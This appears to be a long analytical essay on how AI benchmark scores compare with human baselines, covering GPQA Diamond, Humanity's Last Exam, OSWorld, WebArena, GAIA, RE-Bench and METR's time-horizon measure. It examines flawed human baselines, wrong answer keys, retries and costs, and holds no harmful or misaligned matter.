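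Some baselines are more careful. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its human score comes from experts who did not write the questions, and whose expertise was matched to the subfield of each task. They answered every question twice, the second time after reading the same background material that the models received. The percentages given for their degrees and fields are consistent with a group of 39 people, about three-quarters of them with doctorates. That is a small group for three sciences, but the paper does report their backgrounds.

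*STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to make such disclosure routine for chemistry and biology evaluations. Its requirements, developed in consultation with 23 experts, also cover tests with no human baseline, for which the developer should explain why a baseline would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. To show why details matter, the standard gives the example of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it evaluated o3. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but human scores from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison.

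STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by honestly describing a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three developers with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many were inconsistent, and a few details appeared in none. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, so the comparison cannot show whether developers follow it.

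### Expert scores that nobody measured

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional medicine. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced it, estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, but no group of experts took the test. For questions from real exams with published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile. For the rest, they made an educated guess.

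The uncertainty matters because models scored close to that figure for a while. In OpenAI's September 2024 comparison, GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and the two versions of o1 scored 90.8% and 92.3%. If the estimate is two points too high, GPT-4o outscored the experts, and if it is three points too low, none of the three models did. Stanford HAI nevertheless lists MMLU among the benchmarks on which frontier systems meet or exceed established human performance.

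The evidence is weaker for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that its creators meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says experts score around 90% in their own fields but cites no measurement. The main results table in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper that presents the test, lists eight models and no people.

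The paper reports an audit that makes the 90% figure doubtful. The organisers recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After revising the set, the organisers repeated the audit on another 200 questions and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. If that is the share of official answers that experts would reject after discussion, an expert who never made a mistake would score about 85%. Real experts do make mistakes, so an average of 90% seems unattainable.

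The best model score on the exam rose from about 8% at launch to 48.4% by February 2026. Because the exam has no measured expert score, nobody can say when models overtake experts on it.

The launch scores are also biased, in the opposite direction to the validators' scores on Diamond. The organisers accepted a question only if a group of frontier models had failed on it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The group included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and the launch results then reported scores for the same models. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. Much of the early gap between those models and an imagined expert came from how the organisers chose the questions.

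### What "60% above the experts" means

Stanford HAI puts different benchmarks on one chart by dividing the best model's score by the human baseline. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people did. The chart makes it easy to see when a model passed people, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows this for the best GPQA Diamond score of 2025, which was 93%.

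| Human baseline | 93% as a share of the baseline | Highest possible value | Value for blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.2% | 115% | 123% | 31% |
| 69.7% | 133% | 143% | 36% |
| 65% | 143% | 154% | 38% |

The same model's lead would appear almost three times as large with a 65% baseline as with Stanford HAI's 81.2%. The last column shows that, on this scale, someone who knew no science would still reach about a third of the expert level.

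AISI's best model in biology could score about 60% higher than the experts because the experts had scored only 38%. Against a baseline of 81.2%, a model would need an impossible 130% to lead by the same proportion.

Whether models are further ahead of biologists on AISI's questions or of scientists on Diamond depends on the measure. The best model's score is 60% higher than the experts' on AISI's questions and 15% higher on Diamond, and the leads in percentage points, 23 and 12, fall in the same order. Error rates reverse that order. AISI's experts got 62% of answers wrong and the best model 39%, so the experts made 1.6 times as many errors. On Diamond the figures are 18.8% and 7%, or 2.7 times as many. For someone who has to catch a model's mistakes, the share of wrong answers is the most useful of these numbers, and a chart of relative scores doesn't show it.

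The wording around such charts can also mislead. In discussing the scaled results, Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose to "close to 100%" in 2025. Two leading models from late that year, both described in the same chapter, solved only about 76% and 77% of the tasks. The 100% appears to be a percentage of the human baseline, not of the tasks.

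### Wrong answer keys

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, people who give the right answer lose marks. Tedeschi and colleagues found faulty questions in SuperGLUE, including one that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is yes.

GPQA has such errors too. Its creator, in the NYU post, expects up to about a third of all the questions collected to contain mistakes. The creator estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, probably near the top of that range, because two experts rarely both reach the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. The second validator pointed out that one physics question, about the operators that describe noise in a quantum system, was worded incorrectly, and one of its coefficients was also wrong.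 But a physicist could still find the intended answer by eliminating the other options, so a mistake does not always make a question useless.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked seven of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable because new experts who reviewed the set disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had also doubted the answer. Seven is an estimate, since the new experts may have been wrong in some cases.

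Statistical methods give a similar number but can't establish whether the answer keys are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions where the pattern of models' answers suggests the key might be wrong. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same "wrong" option. Either the key is wrong, or the option is an incorrect answer that misleads only models that know some science.

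Evidence from medicine makes a wrong answer key more plausible. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined medical questions that all twelve of its models had missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5, which could not see the models' answers, judged the key wrong in 59 of the 94, and a second reviewer told to defend the key could not do so. On 445 questions where the four leading models disagreed, the audit found fault with only 60 keys. But the audit was done by AI, and Claude may share the other models' misconceptions. Clinicians would need to check the flagged questions to confirm that the keys are wrong.

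If seven Diamond keys are wrong, a scientist who always knew the right answer would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, plus any marks for matching a wrong key by accident. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. According to the NYU post, scores above that ceiling increasingly reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes, which the benchmark was not meant to measure.

The ceiling is much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, though estimates differ. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the non-profit FutureHouse found about 29% of biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading. The exam's organisers found 18% disagreement in a similar subset. They attribute much of the difference to method. When they counted a question as flawed if even one expert disagreed, their figure rose to 25%.

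The way the organisers chose questions probably raised the share with wrong answer keys. Models fail on a question with a wrong key even if they know the subject, so such questions easily pass a filter for difficulty. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the questions that went on to human review. Reviewers would catch some, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

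Researchers have begun correcting errors in the benchmarks. *HLE-Verified* (2026) labels each question's answer as correct, revised or uncertain, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now includes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the first four tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose, but their rankings stayed broadly similar. These corrections matter more for comparisons with people than for comparisons between models, because testers can easily rerun a model on the corrected test but seldom retest the experts.

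Benchmark error rates need checking as much as human baselines do. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates of up to 42%, the highest for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which flags fifty suspicious questions for experts to review. The axis on Stanford HAI's chart reads "Precision@50", which normally means the share of fifty flagged items that turn out to be faulty, so the 42% seems to describe the flagged questions and not the whole benchmark. OpenAI observed in 2024 that models did so well on GSM8K that it no longer separated them, which would be very unlikely if nearly half of all its questions were invalid.

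### Do the crossings survive these corrections?

One could accept all these criticisms and still argue that models have outscored people by wide margins on many tests, and that no plausible correction would reverse this. GPQA Diamond is a good benchmark for checking this argument because enough is known about its errors to quantify them.

The comparison also has to account for leaked questions, which can raise a model's score without affecting the human baseline. If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the answers and would score *t* on the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*. Setting *t* to the experts' score and solving for *c* gives the fraction it would have to have memorised for that to explain its whole lead.

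The table applies this and the other corrections to GPT-6 Astra and to o1, which was the first model to outscore OpenAI's recruits if its preview version is not counted. The row on wrong keys shows the worst case for the models, in which the recruits lost a mark on all seven faulty questions and the models gave the same wrong answer as the key every time.

| Check | o1, 77.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3% |
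|---|---|---|
| Lead over OpenAI's recruits (69.7%) | 7.6 points | 26.6 points |
| The same lead in standard errors | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Lead over the recruits if seven keys are wrong | 4.2 points | 23.9 points |
| Memorised share that would explain the lead | 25% | 88% |
| Lead over the validators (81.2%) | −3.9 points | 15.1 points |

o1's lead is fragile. It is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the errors in the two scores are independent, and memorising a quarter of the answers would be enough to explain it. Test settings could matter as much. Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Outside testers' scores for o1 were much closer to OpenAI's, so an error that large is unlikely for o1.

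None of these checks eliminates GPT-6 Astra's lead. The selection of questions inflated the validators' score, but the model would still need to have memorised 80% of the answers to have no real lead over them. If seven answers in Diamond's key are wrong, a scientist who got every question right would score about the same as GPT-6 Astra, so even a better group of experts could not beat it by a measurable margin on Diamond.

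The number of benchmarks on which AI has passed the human score is weaker evidence than the size of its lead. Many of the flaws that Tedeschi and colleagues found, such as low pay, rushed work and faulty answer keys, lower human scores, so repeating the comparison on ten benchmarks with the same flaws does not remove the bias. By 2023, AI systems had outscored people on six of the eight popular language benchmarks in their review, and led by almost 20 points on RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school exams. Many of these systems had specialised training for the tests. ChatGPT, a general model without such training, scored below the human baseline on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which they report its results. At that time, a large lead on a benchmark did not mean that AI was generally better at reading than people.

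Repeated results are stronger evidence when the tests have different weaknesses. AISI's private, open-ended biology questions leave little room for memorising or guessing. The experts scored 38% on them, and would have to be capable of about 61% for the best model's lead to disappear. That error of 23 points would be twice the difference between the two groups of experts on Diamond. Unmotivated or badly matched experts might explain part of it, but probably not all. The date of AISI's first biology crossing, at the beginning of 2024, is less certain. A model that has only just passed the experts has a small lead, so an error of a few points in the human score could move the crossing to an earlier or later model.

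## When did agents catch up with people on computer, web and research tasks?

On OSWorld, a test of everyday work on a desktop computer, agents passed the human score between December 2025 and April 2026. The date depends on how many attempts the agent got and whether it could write code as well as click. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best agent was 4 points short of the human score in early 2026. On GAIA, a set of questions that take some research to answer, the best agent was 17.5 points short in September 2025. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, agents in 2024 beat experts who had two hours but lost to experts who had eight hours.

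### What the people had to do

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe 369 tasks in a web browser, office programs, an image editor and other common software. The tasks come largely from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reproduces one instruction: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent sees the screen and sends mouse movements and keystrokes. When it stops, a script checks the result, for example by opening the saved spreadsheet or looking for Amazon's cookies in the browser to see whether they are gone. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and to pass those the agent must recognise that they can't be done.

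The human score comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%) and took a median of 112 seconds per task.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a shop, and added a map, an encyclopedia and user manuals. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums in the encyclopedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map and write it into a file on the code-hosting site. A program then checks the contents of that file. When the task is to answer a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and where the wording could vary, GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same thing.

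Five graduate students in computer science attempted 170 of WebArena's 812 tasks, with largely the same instructions as the models. They completed 133, or 78.24%, in an average of 110 seconds each.

GAIA has 466 questions, each with one short answer. An easy one asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to a US government website. A hard one uses a NASA photograph of two astronauts. Answering it requires identifying the astronaut who looks smaller, finding the other members of that astronaut's training group, and working out which of them spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. The answer is "White; 5876", and a reply has to match it almost exactly.

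*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) estimates that paid annotators answered its questions correctly 92% of the time. They could browse the web and use other tools, and typically needed 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex. The estimate comes from the stage at which annotators checked each other's questions, and the organisers repaired or removed any question on which the annotators disagreed. It therefore has the same selection bias as the validators' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond.

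### Slips and unclear instructions

People got GPQA questions wrong mainly because they didn't know the science, but the students who took WebArena and OSWorld often failed tasks they were able to do.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed recordings of the WebArena attempts and found that in half the failures, the student had misread the request, given an incomplete answer or left the job unfinished. For example, an answer might give the distance of a journey instead of the time, or a customer's name without the email address. If a second look had caught all these mistakes, the students would have scored about 89%. People scored 88% when Xie and colleagues tested them on 100 WebArena tasks as a comparison for OSWorld.

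*WebATLAS* (2025), which describes an agent for websites, says that many of WebArena's tasks cannot be performed and takes the 78% as the share that can. The recordings and the 88% are both evidence against a ceiling of 78%. The tasks that are impossible by design don't explain the failures either, since the reported percentages imply that the students were given seven of them and recognised all seven as impossible.

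On OSWorld, the students' scores were nearly the same for every kind of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs such as the browser to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. They did slightly better with the unfamiliar professional programs, an image editor and a code editor, than with the browser, which suggests that missing knowledge was not their main problem. GPT-4o's scores varied far more. In one set-up, it completed 42% of operating-system tasks and 6% of office tasks.

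Some OSWorld instructions were also unclear. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, gives several examples. One task asked for a purple background without specifying the shade. Another asked the user to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it was already unavailable, so it was unclear whether to report success or call the task impossible. A person who knows how to use the computer can still fail such tasks.

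These human scores are therefore easier to raise than GPQA's. A group that double-checked its work, or used these office programs every day, would probably score well above 72% on OSWorld, whereas extra care would not help a physicist much with organic chemistry. An agent outscoring the students is also weaker evidence about whether people can supervise it, because someone who duplicated the wrong slides in a hurry could still look at an agent's finished presentation and see whether it had duplicated the right ones.

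### OSWorld from 12% to 90%

In April 2024, the best result Xie and colleagues obtained was 12.24%, from GPT-4 working with a text description of the screen. No model working from screenshots alone reached 6%. By the summer of 2025, the best agent had reached 60.76%. According to Stanford HAI, Claude Opus 4.5 had the leading score in early 2026, at 66.3%, about 6 points below the students.

Other results from the same winter were already higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) republishes the results that the OSWorld team has verified, and *Introducing GPT-5.4* adds a score from the model's developer, OpenAI. The table gives the first result above 72.4% under each set of conditions.

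| Conditions | Date | Agent or model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts per task, may write code | December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% |
| One attempt, may write code | February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
| Developer's own test | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| One attempt, no separate coding channel, verified | April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 | 73.1% and 80.4% |

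The December result beat the students by less than one task. GPT-5.4's result was the one that attracted attention, because a general-purpose model had passed the human score without a specialist agent built around it. The Next Web (2026) reported it on 5 March, the day of the release. GPT-5.2, released three months earlier, had scored 47.3%. But GPT-5.4 led the students by only 2.6 points, little more than the standard error of their score, which is about 2.3 points with 369 tasks. On 8 March, OSWorld's team recorded 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about one task short of the students.

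The leads soon grew too large to be due to chance. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% without a separate coding channel, a lead of 13.6 points, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed had scored 90.2% with such a channel, a lead of 17.8 points.

Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 scored both above and below the human score. In the verified results, agents that used this model and no other, with one attempt per task, scored between 64.4% and 76.3%. They differed in the software around the model, which controls what information the model receives, how many steps it may take and whether it can run code. Whether Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed the students therefore depends on that software.

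### The students took an older version

All the results from the summer of 2025 onwards come from a revised test that the students never took. XLANG Lab released this version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, after working through about 300 reported problems with the original, which had been in use for 15 months. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some scoring scripts rejected correct work, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but gave the same result. To keep scores comparable, the team mostly corrected the scripts and rewrote instructions only where it had to.

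XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* did not test people again for its revised version, so the 72% human score in its charts is the figure from 2024. On the project's website, it asks developers to compare new results with other results from the revised version, but the human score is the only figure that does not come from that version.

How much this matters depends on how many of the students' 102 failures would now count as successes. If the old scripts also marked the students, and corrections turned only ten of those failures into successes, the human score would rise to 75.1% and GPT-5.4 would no longer be ahead. The students would need 51 more successes, half of their failures, to overtake Claude Fable 5, and 66 more to overtake the agent that scored 90.2%.

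Ten is easy to believe, but fifty-one is much harder to believe because slips and misreadings probably account for many of the failures. Still, nobody can rule out fifty-one without testing a new group of people. The corrections could also have hurt the students' results on some tasks, since some corrections added conditions, such as using only an image editor's built-in features.

The old figure may also be too low for the new test because of who sent in the reports. Many came from organisations that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A developer whose agent fails a task has good reason to check whether the script was wrong, and no one had the same motive to check the students' failures.

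### Longer tasks and partial credit

Epoch AI describes most OSWorld tasks as realistic but simple, needing fewer than ten steps, and notes that many don't require a graphical interface. A score of 90% on them is therefore little evidence of how well an agent would handle a whole afternoon's work. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a separate test of 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

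The new test is scored both by the share of tasks an agent fully completes and by partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 leads in partial credit with 77.67%, but it completes only 44.33% of the tasks.

Developers tend to advertise the higher, partial-credit score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is a partial-credit score on different tasks from the original test, so it is not directly comparable to the 72.4% that students scored there. Steel.dev, a site that collects such results, lists a score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 41.7% of tasks finished in full, on a version whose tasks and grading Anthropic had modified.

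The scoring method can change which agent ranks higher. With partial credit, Simular's agent scores 73.0% and Claude Opus 5 at its medium setting scores 64.85%, but Opus completes 33% of the tasks and Simular's agent completes 28%. The completion rate is more useful to a person deciding whether to accept the work, because someone still has to find what is wrong with a report that is three-quarters right.

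### WebArena and GAIA

WebArena's scores started at about the same level as OSWorld's. Zhou and colleagues' best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks in 2023, and Stanford HAI reports that the best agent in early 2026 completed 74.3%.

In the best-known comparison between GPT-4 and people on this test, GPT-4 and the students had different instructions, which slightly raised GPT-4's starting score. The students were warned that some tasks might be impossible, but GPT-4's 14.41% comes from a run without that warning. With the warning, GPT-4 scored 11.70% and gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done.

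Whether agents have caught up with people on WebArena depends on which human baseline is used. The agents' 74.3% is 3.9 points below the five graduate students' score, which has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But 74.3% is almost 14 points below the 88% that Xie and colleagues measured for people.

This benchmark also has a revised version, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which uses it, explains that it keeps the original setting but has audited tasks and reference answers, and is scored by fixed rules. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on it, compared with 74.3% on the original, but both the agents and the scoring methods differed. The students' 78% was measured on the original.

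People had their largest lead on the GAIA test. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that they scored 94% on the easiest level and 87% on the hardest, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 30% and 0%. Mialon and colleagues had chosen the plug-ins by hand for each question, so GPT-4's overall score of 15% depended partly on human judgement. AutoGPT, a program in which GPT-4 chose its own tools, scored 5%.

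The best accuracy on GAIA then rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September, according to Stanford HAI, still well below the annotators' 92%. People have an advantage on GAIA that they lack on GPQA, because a patient adult can follow each step of a GAIA question, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time, with independent errors, answers only 74% of the questions correctly.

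### Retries, steps and money

The students had one attempt at each OSWorld task. Agent S3, the first agent to outscore them, made ten attempts at each task and chose the one it judged best. With a single attempt it scored 66.0%, 6 points below the students. Choosing from ten attempts had raised an earlier version, built on GPT-5, from 62.6% to 69.9%.

Other evaluations are more generous. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent for GAIA, defines Pass@N as the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is correct, though it mainly reports results from single attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 94% with four attempts, above GAIA's human score, but its user would have up to four different answers and no way of knowing which to believe. Agent S3's method avoids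 this problem because the agent must choose one attempt before the script scores it.

Step limits matter at least as much as retries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. In 2024, Xie and colleagues set a limit of 15, which they considered enough for most tasks. Part of the rise in scores since then comes from allowing agents more steps, although 2024 models would probably have gained less from them.

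Extra computation also takes time. *Agent Alpha* (2026) describes an agent that explores several possible sequences of actions and backs out of the poor ones. Built on GPT-5 mini, it completed 64.27% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 54.29% for Agent S3 on the same model. It averaged 1,117 seconds per task, compared with 313 for Agent S3. The students' median was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took them 900 seconds or more. Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 had failed, but the totals imply that it failed about 20 that Agent S3 had solved.

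A slightly higher score can cost much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran agents on GAIA's 165 public questions and recorded the cost. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2%, one fewer correct answer, for $122. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 37.0% for $415 when run in another developer's software without the high reasoning setting.

Those bills come to about $4 per question for Claude Opus 4 and 74 cents for the cheaper model. A person paid $20 an hour who took 6 to 17 minutes per question would cost $2 to $5.70. In 2025, an employer who chose Claude Opus 4 over a person for this kind of work would have paid about the same for 65% accuracy instead of 92%. The cheaper model might have been worth using if someone could spot its errors quickly.

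"Better than people" could mean that an agent does better than a person with one attempt each, in the same time, or for the same money. The OSWorld results of 2026 establish the first, subject to the doubts about the revised test, but not the other two. Agent Alpha had nineteen minutes for each task, and a student given that long could have checked the work several times.

### Two hours or thirty-two

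RE-Bench compared people and agents given the same amount of time, and varied that amount. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, released the benchmark in November 2024, and Wijk, Lin and colleagues described it in *RE-Bench*. Its seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research include making code for graphics processors run faster and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run.

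The human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Each problem comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and the organisers' own strong solution scores 1. Of the attempts, 82% improved on the poor solution and 24% matched or beat the strong one.

With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as much as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as much as the best agent.

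The 32 hours in the last comparison are the total across several separate attempts, of which only the best counts. For the experts, this represents four people each spending eight hours on the problem. The agents could also split their time, often into much shorter attempts. Keeping the best result is fair here because results are measurable. Someone with four versions of a program, for example, can time them and use the fastest.

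The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, while an expert might spend the first hour or two reading the code. An expert who has read the code but not changed it scores 0, so the average human score after two hours was low, and the agents were scoring four times as much as people who had barely started. Experts gained more from additional hours because they could build on what they had learned, whereas agents tended to stall.

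There were exceptions even then. On the problem about graphics processors, an agent using o1-preview found a faster solution than any of the experts.

RE-Bench therefore gives no single date when agents caught up with experts. In late 2024 agents were ahead under short time limits, but experts overtook them somewhere between two and eight hours. The models tested are now two years old, and the experts' lead at 32 hours is the finding that newer models are most likely to have overturned. METR has since used the RE-Bench problems to estimate time horizons, which measure an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete.

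### Medals and first solves

Recruiting 61 experts for a day each is expensive, and two other benchmarks get their human reference from competitions that had already taken place.

MLE-bench uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent succeeds if its entry would have won a medal. Stanford HAI reports that the success rate rose from about 17% in 2024 to 64.4% in early 2026. The people on those leaderboards had chosen to enter, and many had weeks to improve their entries, so a medal is a demanding standard. But MLE-bench had to split the data into new training and test sets, so agents' entries are scored on different test data from the human entries. Winning methods from old contests are also often public.

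Cybench consists of 40 problems from cybersecurity competitions. For human comparison, it uses the time the first successful team took to solve each problem, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Agents working without hints solved 15% of the problems in 2024 and 93% (37 of 40) by early 2026.

There is no comparable human score for that 93%. Each problem was solved by at least one team, so people as a group score 100% by construction, while a typical competitor working alone would score much less. The first solve time comes from the fastest team in the competition and may be far shorter than an ordinary professional would need. First solve times rank the problems by difficulty, which helps show how hard a problem an agent can solve, but an agent that solves a problem with a 25-hour first solve time has not necessarily beaten the team that solved it first.

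## What does human working time measure once agents pass the people tested?

METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, and rates an agent by the length of task it completes half the time. On this measure, agents went from tasks of two seconds in 2019 to tasks of at least 16 hours in May 2026. The people METR timed succeeded half the time only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. Beyond that length, the hours are a scale of difficulty and no longer describe what a typical person in the test could do. They are based on the minority of people who finished the longer tasks and, for most of the longest, on researchers' estimates.

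### From stopwatch to horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

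METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The seven RE-Bench problems all count as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds on one by matching the average score of people who spent about that long on it.

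Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *h* and *β* are fitted to that agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

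The formula gives odds of success of (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so if *β* is 1, halving the length of the task doubles the odds. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, which at the same *β* requires a task a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Many analysts give the slope in log-odds per doubling of task length. A *β* of 1 is about 0.7 in those units, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

For other slopes, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that it was usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a larger gap for that model, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a factor of almost 11. This corresponds to a slope of only 0.4 per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 did well for its time on long tasks but failed more short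 ones than its 50% horizon would suggest.

Someone who wants to rely on an agent's work without checking it would need a success rate such as 99%, and the curve is not useful at that level. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

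### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table gives the 50% horizon of leading models. GPT-2's figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and those for GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart. Dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, where the date is when METR published its estimate.

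| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
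| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every six months. Growth was faster in the later years. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

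The choice of tasks accounts for part of this acceleration. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 others. The doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days on the old suite. The revision cut GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it regards as the natural result of selecting tasks without a rigid rule.

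In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the table's January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high.

Horizons have grown enormously despite these changes, since a factor of two matters little in a series that spans a factor of more than 20,000. But the changes matter a great deal when comparing two models released a few months apart. The 95% intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap between 2.8 and 8.0 hours, although the two models' errors are related, so the comparison is a little more certain than the intervals suggest.

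### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that an agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026 it had few of the latter. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. The Decoder reports that only five are designed for 16 hours or longer. On the web page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

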